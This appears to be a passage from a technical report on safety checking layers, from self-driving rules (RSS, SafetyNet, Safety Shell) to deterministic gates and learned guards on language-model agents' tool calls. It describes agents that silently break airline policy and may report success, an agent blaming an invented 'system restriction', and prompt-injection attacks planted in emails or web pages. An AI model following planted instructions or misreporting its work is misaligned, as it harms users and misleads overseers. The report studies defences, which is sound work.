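The distance to the car ahead is one such limit. The best-known rule for it belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the rule from the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes more gently than the car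 ahead. The gap must be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- *d*: the minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- *v*ᵣ and *v*_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time
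- *b*_min: the least braking the rear car will apply after that
- *b*_max: the hardest braking expected of the front car

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m during its response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 40.4 m.

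The result depends strongly on the assumed braking. The last column of the table below shows how many cars an hour could pass in one lane if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,700 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,400 |
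| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m | 1,000 |

Raising *b*_min from 4 to 6 m/s² almost halves the gap, but it commits the car to braking harder in an emergency, which may be impossible on a wet road. The last row assumes the front car can stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

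A car closer than *d* to the car ahead must make a "proper response" under RSS. It may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b*_min until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay where it is until then. It can be proved that such a car never hits the car ahead. The gap must fall below *d* before it can reach zero. When it falls below *d*, the car begins its proper response, and the formula for *d* guarantees enough room for it. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small.

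When several cars are nearby, the self-driving car calculates a proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up. A rule that made drivers accelerate away from a tailgater could conflict with the rule to brake for the car ahead.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *b*_max. In the first row of the table, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. In the worst case, the rear car then needs 5 m more than it has and hits the front car at about 6 m/s. RSS also cannot protect a car from every mistake by others. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, so RSS aims to ensure only that the car never causes an accident. The formula also needs correct positions and speeds. Mobileye deals with sensing errors separately, through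 the redundant subsystems discussed in the section on rules for combining several models.

### What SafetyNet's layer achieved

Vitelli and colleagues tested their planner on 80 hours of recorded driving from Palo Alto and San Francisco, which they had kept out of its training. They divided the recordings into 25-second scenes and let a simulated car drive through each one, with and without the fallback layer. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles:

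| | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here includes coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the road's edge. Overly passive driving means falling behind the human driver in the recording while going more than 5 m/s slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider the extra passivity a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

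The car's safety came mostly from the rules. Without the rule layer, collisions fell only slowly as training data increased, but with it they were close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Many of the network's errors were also easy for a rule to catch. It planned paths that cut corners, treated large vehicles such as buses as car-sized, and sometimes failed to give way near traffic lights. The failure to give way was a side effect of artificial disturbances added during training.

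A few errors got past the layer. In one simulated scene, it let the car drive close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, because no rule set a minimum distance from that line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path left too little room between the two vehicles.

Even with the layer, the simulated car had a collision about every 220 miles, which is far too often for a car without a driver. The simulation was also lenient. Other road users could speed up or slow down to avoid the car. More importantly, the scenes contained only what the perception system had reported during the original drive. If it had missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian was also missing from the simulation, so the car could not hit them.

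The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for 7.9% of the driving time, but Vitelli and colleagues do not report how many of these interventions were necessary. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car has about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

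### When the car's picture of the road is wrong

SafetyNet's planner and its fallback layer use the same list of objects, so neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from it. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) compares designs in which the check has its own information. It does so by fault injection, deliberately introducing an error and recording what happens.

They call a car's perception and planning software a channel, and the channel's picture of its surroundings a world model. One car in the comparison had a single channel and no check. The guarded cars had these designs:

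- Monitor and brake: a simpler safety channel tests the main channel's path against its own world model, and stops the car if it predicts a collision.
- Fused free space: the main planner may use only the space that both its own world model and the safety channel's show as empty. If its path is still unsafe, a fallback planner stops the car.
- RSS limits: two extra world models help to check the car's commands against RSS distances. The car has to brake or limit its steering if a command breaks them, but it has no second planner.
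- Safety Shell: this is the team's own design, with two or three complete channels that can each continue the journey. A written procedure tests every channel's path against every world model and chooses which channel drives.

The simulated cars drove at 29 to 90 km/h. Availability is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal in reasonable time. The results for missed objects combine runs with a pedestrian walking in the car's lane and runs with an oncoming vehicle at a junction. In the last column, one channel falsely reports a pedestrian in the lane.

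| | One channel misses an object: collisions | Availability | Two channels miss it: collisions | Availability | Ghost pedestrian: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | not tested |
| Monitor and brake | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fused free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| RSS limits | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
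| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Every type of check prevented all collisions when only one channel missed the object, but the designs differed in whether the car could continue afterwards. The monitor stopped the car and ended the journey each time. The car with RSS limits handled the oncoming vehicle but remained stuck behind the pedestrian, because it had no other planner to find a way round. Both of these designs also made an unnecessary emergency stop for the ghost pedestrian, braking at 8 m/s². The other designs braked at 0.6 m/s² or less.

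When two channels missed the same object, every design with only two world models crashed in every run. Adding a check therefore did not help when the check missed the same object as the planner. When both channels planned a dangerous path but their world models were correct, none of the guarded cars crashed. They also did not crash when each channel missed a different object, because each object still appeared in at least one world model.

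The Safety Shell avoids unnecessary stops by giving a channel time to correct itself. In one test, a pedestrian is about to cross the road. The preferred channel places the pedestrian too far away and plans to drive on, but the second channel has the correct position. The procedure calculates that the car can follow the preferred path for another 1.6 seconds before only emergency braking would avoid a collision. The engineers have set the second channel to take over at 1.5 seconds, so the preferred channel keeps control for one more step of 0.1 seconds. It does not correct its path in that time, so the second channel takes over and the car continues without an emergency stop.

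These percentages do not predict how often any of the designs would crash in traffic. Hanselaar and colleagues introduced each fault on purpose, in at most two channels, so the designs with three world models always had one that worked. The tests did not measure how often real channels miss the same object, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. Apart from the injected faults, every world model predicted movements accurately for up to three seconds, which probably made the simpler safety channels look better than they are. The risk level at which the Safety Shell reacts also depends on the experimenter's judgement of what is unreasonable. The team warns against generalising from ten tests to all driving.

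### NVIDIA's parallel stack

By 2026, companies had combined checking layers with much more capable planners. The chip maker NVIDIA sells driving software, DRIVE AV, that contains an end-to-end system, a network trained as a whole from sensor input to driving output. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the system's model, Alpamayo, was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out" (Axios, *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026).

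The software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a "parallel classical safety stack" beside the network, according to NVIDIA's announcement. In a diagram from an NVIDIA product brief (2025), the end-to-end network proposes one plan, and a modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning stages supplies a fallback. Safety guardrails then pass either the validated end-to-end plan or the fallback to the car's controls. Constellation Research reports that Huang also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software.

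This arrangement resembles Simplex, with the network as the advanced controller. The second system has its own perception, so it might detect an object that the network misses, which SafetyNet's layer could not do. But a "classical" system can still include learned components. Finding people in camera images normally takes a neural network, so the fallback plan probably depends on learned perception too.

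Most of the outside evidence about the product concerns parts other than the guardrails. The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, partly for its active safety features. The certification company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its operating system, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. None of these results shows how often the guardrails choose the right plan. In the CLA, the software is a level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and is the last fallback.

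### How deterministic is Waymo's layer?

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths the company's learned planner proposes. The post did not explain what the layer consisted of. Gravell presumed in a summary of the post that the layer was not learned.

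Waymo's later post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer as "AI-based". According to the post, the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to check every path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". It acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

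The mention of reinforcement learning suggests that at least part of the layer is learned. Learned models might supply only the inputs, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds, while written rules apply the limits. SafetyNet may already have worked this way, since its collision check depended on a prediction module. Or a learned model might determine whether a path is legal or safe. That model would be a second learned component rather than a guard rail, even if it were deterministic.

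Waymo's wording fits a mixture of the two. Stopping distances have exact formulas, so there is little reason to learn them. Traffic law is harder to write down because it includes cases such as a police officer waving cars through a red light.

Even a fully written limit can be unsafe if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the RSS rule from the first row of the table above gets the front car's speed from a learned model, which outputs 23 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s. The rule then requires a gap of 32.3 m instead of 40.4 m, so the car drives about 8 m too close even though the calculation is deterministic and correct.

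Waymo calls its layer independent, but neither post gives enough detail to tell how independent of the planner it is. According to the December post, a single foundation model produces both the planned paths and "signals for trajectory validation", and Waymo derives the smaller onboard models from it. If the validation signals come from the same network as the path, one error could affect both.

Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a driver, and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. These company figures describe the whole system, so they do not show how much the validation layer contributes. Neither post gives the share of paths the layer rejects.

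### The case for leaving the layer out

Supporters of pure end-to-end driving argue that hand-written rules and hand-designed stages limit how well a car can drive. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, as saying that the company's older modular software was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced that software with an end-to-end network. Wayve, a British start-up, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies also cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple designs trained on more data tend to beat designs that rely on human expertise.

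End-to-end training also saves work. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that it requires fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect separate modules. Adding a checking layer brings back some of this work. RSS, for example, needs the position and speed of every nearby car. A network that turns images directly into steering commands does not output these, so engineers have to add a second perception system, as NVIDIA does, or make the network output objects as an intermediate step, as Waymo does.

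The tests above offer some support for leaving the layer out. SafetyNet's layer made the car more passive, and two of the guarded designs in the Safety Shell comparison made emergency stops for a nonexistent pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues also warn that a simple fallback planner may not be able to handle the complex situations that cause problems for the main planner. If the learned planner is much better than the fallback, some interventions will replace a good path with a worse one, and the share that do so may grow as planners improve.

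The main difficulty for this position is proving that the network is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planner, including retraining the network, would mean starting again. Koopman similarly argues that switching to end-to-end learning creates "a completely different vehicle", so earlier safety data does not carry over. As with Simplex, the proof behind a written check still holds after the network is retrained. But that proof does not cover errors in perception, so a checking layer reduces the testing needed but does not remove it.

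Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end network went wrong is close to impossible. Koopman calls the approach "seductive" because it makes the first 90% of the job much easier.

Waymo is the most prominent critic of pure end-to-end systems, although it too prefers fewer, larger models. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, but it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with years of testing, and that the debate remains open.

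Waymo and Wayve disagree less about engineering than their publicity suggests. Understanding AI reports that Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, adjusting every part of the network to reduce errors in the final path. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how they divide it into parts. Wayve's diagram of its software includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that a company cannot simply add more data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants a system that is still end-to-end but also safe by design.

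A fair test would run a current end-to-end planner through the same scenes with and without a checking layer, and count both collisions and unnecessary interventions. Vitelli and colleagues did much of this in 2021 with a far weaker planner. The accounts from NVIDIA, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve described here contain no such comparison.

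## Rule checks on the actions of language-model agents

Researchers have compared language-model agents with and without a checking layer. These agents act by calling software tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. Their actions are easier to check than a car's because each one is a function name with a list of arguments. The facts needed to judge an action are often in a database, so the check doesn't need cameras or predictions about other road users.

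### A gate on every call

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use the term gate for a guard rail on tool calls. They define it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate reads the database but never writes to it, and it does not call a language model. If every gate allows the tool call, the tool runs. If any gate rejects it, the tool does not run, the database stays unchanged, and the agent receives a message with the reason in place of the tool's result. The agent can then try something else, whereas a shield for a physical controller would substitute a permitted action.

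Gates matter most for permissive tools, which accept any well-formed call. A permissive cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The policy appears only in the agent's instructions, so compliance depends on the model applying every rule before every call. If the model misses one, the tool returns no error and the agent may report success. A self-enforcing tool checks the rule itself and returns an error if the call violates it.

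### One forbidden cancellation

The illustration below is based on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reproduces part of the airline's policy, which allows a cancellation on four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

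1. A customer asks to cancel an economy ticket and claims to have bought it this morning. The agent believes this and proposes the call `cancel_reservation` with the reservation number as its argument.
2. The gate looks up the reservation. The record shows an economy ticket bought three days ago, without insurance, for a flight that is still scheduled.
3. None of the four grounds applies, so the gate rejects the call and the reservation stays active.
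4. The agent receives a message such as "Cancellation not allowed: booked 72 hours ago, economy, no insurance, flight not cancelled."
5. The agent makes a new plan. It explains the refusal and offers to move the customer to another flight, which the policy forbids for basic economy but not for ordinary economy.

A customer's false claim about the booking time has no effect on the gate, because the gate takes that time from the database. Reddy and colleagues tested a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates completed it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

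Agents do not always find a new plan, however. In another of the team's tasks, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five trials. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which a customer agreed to a booking but the agent's first call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the call because each attempt required a new confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

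### Four gates on 50 airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand. These block ineligible cancellations, changes to the number of passengers, baggage changes that break the airline's rules, and changes to any record the agent has not yet read. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a trial succeeded if the final database passed the benchmark's check. Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

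| | Without gates | With gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trials per task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| Repeat, 15 trials per task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |

The repeat used new random seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. But it used the same 50 tasks, and the team had no separate tasks for testing the finished gates, so the results do not show how well the gates would work on new requests. Even with the gates, more than half of the trials failed.

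The gates also made the agent more consistent. The benchmark measures consistency as the probability that *k* trials of the same task all succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. A task with three successes in five trials scores 3/10 for *k* = 2. For *k* = 5, the average over all tasks rose from 8.0% without gates to 26.0% with them.

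The four gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues measured this by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not make that call. The counts below pool several runs.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
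| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. The team also tested these four gates together with a fifth, for basic economy tickets, and removed one gate at a time. Success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate, and rose slightly when they removed any other. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it was as deterministic as the rest. If the 161 correct rejections were independent, the rule of three would support an error rate below about 2%, but many came from repeated trials of the same few tasks.

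### How often gates fire, and what happens when they do

A gate can change a trial only if it fires, meaning that it rejects a call. Reddy and colleagues therefore break the gain into two factors:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks

Gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on these rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. These tasks account for 10.0 points of the overall 12.4-point gain (0.52 × 19.2). The other 2.4 points come from the 24 tasks where no gate fired. Success on those tasks rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance.

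Either factor can be close to zero. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, a gate that checked whether the called function existed never fired in 200 test cases, and success stayed about the same. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of their own rules, so a gate's rejection mostly repeats an error that the tool would have returned. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, largely because a bug in the gates blocked some corrected calls. Where developers can change the tool, Reddy and colleagues recommend putting the rule inside it.

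The share of tasks that trigger a gate also depends on how the tasks were chosen. The gain was 30 points on eight airline tasks selected because they often led to violations. Results from tasks selected this way can greatly overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

A stronger model may also need the gates less often. With gpt-5.2 as the agent, gates fired on 18 tasks instead of 26. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this is weak evidence of a gain because the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the team did not repeat the test. Three tasks got worse after gates fired. The gate firings do show that gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes.

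It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from blocking the call and how much from the message explaining the rejection. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have helped as much.

### When the gate itself crashes

When a gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues chose to have the system fail open, which means it records the error and lets the call through. This prevents a bug in a gate from blocking legitimate requests, but it removes the protection just when the data are unusual. For example, if a missing booking time crashes the gate, the agent can cancel the reservation even if the policy forbids it.

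The guard rail in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead fails closed, rejecting a call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed. Yu and colleagues use two forms of rule. When a fact is missing, a prohibition ("block if the ticket is basic economy") lets the call through and a precondition ("block unless the customer has confirmed") blocks it, so they prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authority.

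Failing closed seems the better default for payments and other changes that are hard to undo. A blocked call leaves the database unchanged, so the usual result is an unfinished request.

### From a written policy to rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, and someone has to update them whenever the policy changes. Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that produces the rules from the policy document:

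1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. Each rule names the tools it covers and a condition from a fixed list that a person has written. The model does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A program repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, and a majority vote removes those that appear in too few of the five attempts.
4. The remaining rules go into the gate, each with the sentence it came from.

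The gate makes no model calls. It takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

The third step turned out to be essential. The language model proposed 79 rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy, counting duplicates, and many had structural defects:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
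|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Customers must identify themselves before the agent can use any tool, including the tools that identify them | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation for reading | The agent needs approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| Missing argument | The condition depends on an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Impossible condition | The rule requires identification, but no tool can provide it | 5 | 0 |
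| No specific tool | The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, voting and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate set of proposals, with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of error, so the checks are still needed with a better model.

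These checks compare the names of tools, arguments and conditions, and cannot detect whether a rule means the same as the policy clause it came from. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

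Another error remained after the replay. The rule for the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" blocked the tool that changes flights. But agents also use that tool to upgrade the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The reference rules that the team had written by hand contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

The compiler can also miss a clause. It found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A missed clause causes no error message, and agents can break it freely.

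Despite these gaps, the compiled rules had a large effect. Yu and colleagues used the hand-written set to measure violations, with Gemma, an open model with 26 billion parameters, as the agent. The share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Many of the original violations were changes that the customer had not separately confirmed. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the starting figures are 36.8% and 13.6%.

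Task success followed the pattern that Reddy and colleagues had found. On the airline tasks, the single-trial success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance. The probability of three successes in a row rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. There was no significant change on the retail tasks. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging because they used different models and rules, but both used the same benchmark. NOMOS is also proprietary, so outsiders can read its rules but cannot run the compiler.

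### What a proof covers

Sankar and colleagues go further and prove that their guard rail allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the rules as interpreted in temporal logic. They write the rules in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked mathematical proofs. The policies for airline, retail and telecom agents contain 45 rules, some of which depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up the order it is trying to change.

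They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With it, they made none. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in total, which fall into five overlapping categories:

- The agent lacked authority, because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the record (572 calls).
- The call was invalid, for example because it named an unknown tool (551 calls).
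- A necessary earlier step was missing, such as looking up a flight before cancelling it (411 calls).
- The policy ruled out the action completely, as with cancelling a non-refundable ticket (313 calls).
- The action did not fit the current state, as with cancelling a flight that had already left.

The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of the harm prevented. The 1,702 calls come from two sets of guarded runs and include repeated attempts. Nearly all the invalid calls came from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's device.

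Agents recovered from 5.5% of blocked actions when LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run, and from 9.1% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% with the shorter message, and 70.9% with the longer one. The difference between the longer message and no guard was not significant. Even with the longer message, most blocked actions did not lead to a permitted version of the same action, although in many cases the policy may not have allowed one.

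The proof does not cover whether the 45 rules match the written policy, whether the program that reads the database reports its contents correctly, or whether the customer's words amount to consent. In the tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its mistakes could create a false record of consent.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) similarly write of their own rules that "determinism is not the same as correctness." Their system decides which tools an agent may install and which calls it may make during a task. On 20 test scenarios, logic rules, ordinary code and a language model with full instructions all made the right decision every time. But the team designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that the programs follow the specification.

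Without the parts that handle combinations of calls, the ordinary code still judged all 12 single calls correctly, but only 4 of the 8 sequences. For example, an agent may be allowed to query a database and to update a project page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If it queries the database and then updates the page, it may send private records to an outside service. A gate that checks only the current call and the database cannot catch this, so it also needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

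### The cost in legitimate work

Rules that protect agents against attack can block a lot of legitimate work. Agents read emails, files and web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions to redirect the agent. Yu and colleagues tested their gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, after writing a one-page security policy for each of its four settings. The main rule let the agent send money, messages or files only to recipients the user had named. Payments could also go to recipients in the account's history.

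| Setting | Attack success: no gate | Gate | Legitimate task success: no gate | Gate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the range mainly to where the recipient's name comes from. A user who asks for a payment usually names the payee or has paid them before. In the messaging tasks, the agent often has to act on something it reads, such as an article a colleague posted. The rule cannot distinguish this from an attack, because in both cases the user did not name the target. The losses for travel and banking could be due to chance, since travel has only 20 legitimate tasks and banking only 16.

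The zero for banking does not include 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent made a payment that the attack had asked for, but to someone already in the account's history. The rule allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks.

Sankar and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on DTap, another benchmark of attacks, when they let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks, which are placed in the request itself, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On legitimate telecom tasks, which rarely require changes to data, the success rate stayed at about 75%.

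### Rules that a gate can and cannot decide

A gate can enforce a rule only if the call and the stored data are enough to determine whether the rule is met. The table applies this test to rules from the airline policy and one rule about conversation.

| Rule | What settles it | Can a gate decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A booking has at most five passengers | The call's arguments | Yes |
| The number of passengers cannot change | The arguments and the reservation | Yes |
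| Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking | The booking time and the clock | Yes |
| The customer must confirm each change | The customer's messages | In part |
| Insurance must cover the reason for cancelling | The insurance record and the customer's explanation | In part |
| Do not escalate conflict | Tone, context and the conversation so far | No |

A gate can search a message for the word "yes", but it may not be able to determine what the customer agreed to. Yu and colleagues compared their hand-written rules' verdicts with a language model's on a sample of calls. Of 77 disagreements, 24 were about whether one confirmation could cover several changes. Neither reading is clearly wrong, so the airline would have to choose one before anyone could write the rule. A gate can also check that a customer is insured, but the only evidence of the reason for cancelling is the customer's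 word.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) discusses rules such as "be empathetic" and "avoid medical advice". A program needs criteria it can evaluate for each reply, but the same reply may comfort one person and distress another. A fixed rule applied to one reply at a time will also miss failures that develop gradually, such as a tutor or support agent drifting into an unsuitable role while each reply looks acceptable.

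For such cases, Ramnauth and colleagues use an observer model that checks the main model's replies against written constraints throughout a conversation. They have applied the method in autism therapy at home and in schools. The observer is a second learned component, not a guard rail, and they do not claim that it is absolutely guaranteed to work.

Gates on tool calls also do not affect what an agent writes to a user. In two of the DTap settings, attacks that did harm through the reply itself succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

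### Gates compared with learned guards

A learned guard is a model that reads the policy and the proposed call and decides whether the call is allowed. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They generated requests in simulated software environments, ran the calls an agent proposed in response, and labelled each call as permitted or forbidden. Over ten rounds of training, another model wrote new requests to find violations the guard would miss.

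The table shows results for scenarios similar to those used in training. The right-hand column counts legitimate requests that the guard blocked or the agent refused.

| | Violations that got through | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
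| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained guard did better on both measures than an agent that only had the policy in its instructions. Training reduced the guard's misses, but partly in exchange for more false alarms, which roughly doubled. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model tested without this training, the guard's rate of missed violations was 2.25 points lower, and its rate of stopping legitimate requests was 2.25 points higher.

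Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with a complete set of written rules. Their test policies suit a gate, since they cover things such as limits on amounts, forbidden hours and access to one's own records. They also filtered the test cases with a rule-checking program, keeping only those for which it gave a definite result. A gate with the same information before the call would probably make fewer errors on these cases than the guard's 7% to 8%. Shang and colleagues accept that complete rule checks can be used directly where they exist, and intend the guard for policies that nobody has turned into code. However, they did not test rules that require judgement, so the guard's performance on those is unknown.

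The guard also did much worse on VIOLA, a benchmark that others built from records of several agents working together. It missed violations in 19% of the records that contained them, and raised at least one false alarm in 12 of the 18 records that contained none. These records average about 15 calls each, so even a low false-alarm rate per call can produce a false alarm in many of them.

Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the airline tasks by replacing the gate with a language model that read the conversation before each data-changing call. Task success was about the same, at 47.2% with the model and 47.6% with the gate. But the model judged 347 calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average, while the gate needed microseconds per decision. When the judge was a model that ran on the team's own computers, the probability of five successes in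 a row was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. For rules that can be checked against stored data, a gate is therefore faster and does not depend on the quality of a second model.

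## Training a model for one kind of error

Training made Shang and colleagues' guard miss fewer violations but block about twice as many legitimate requests. Engineers who build a single-metric model make this kind of trade-off deliberately. They can weight one type of error more heavily in training, move the decision threshold, or cap the rate of one error and minimise the other.

### Weighting one error more heavily

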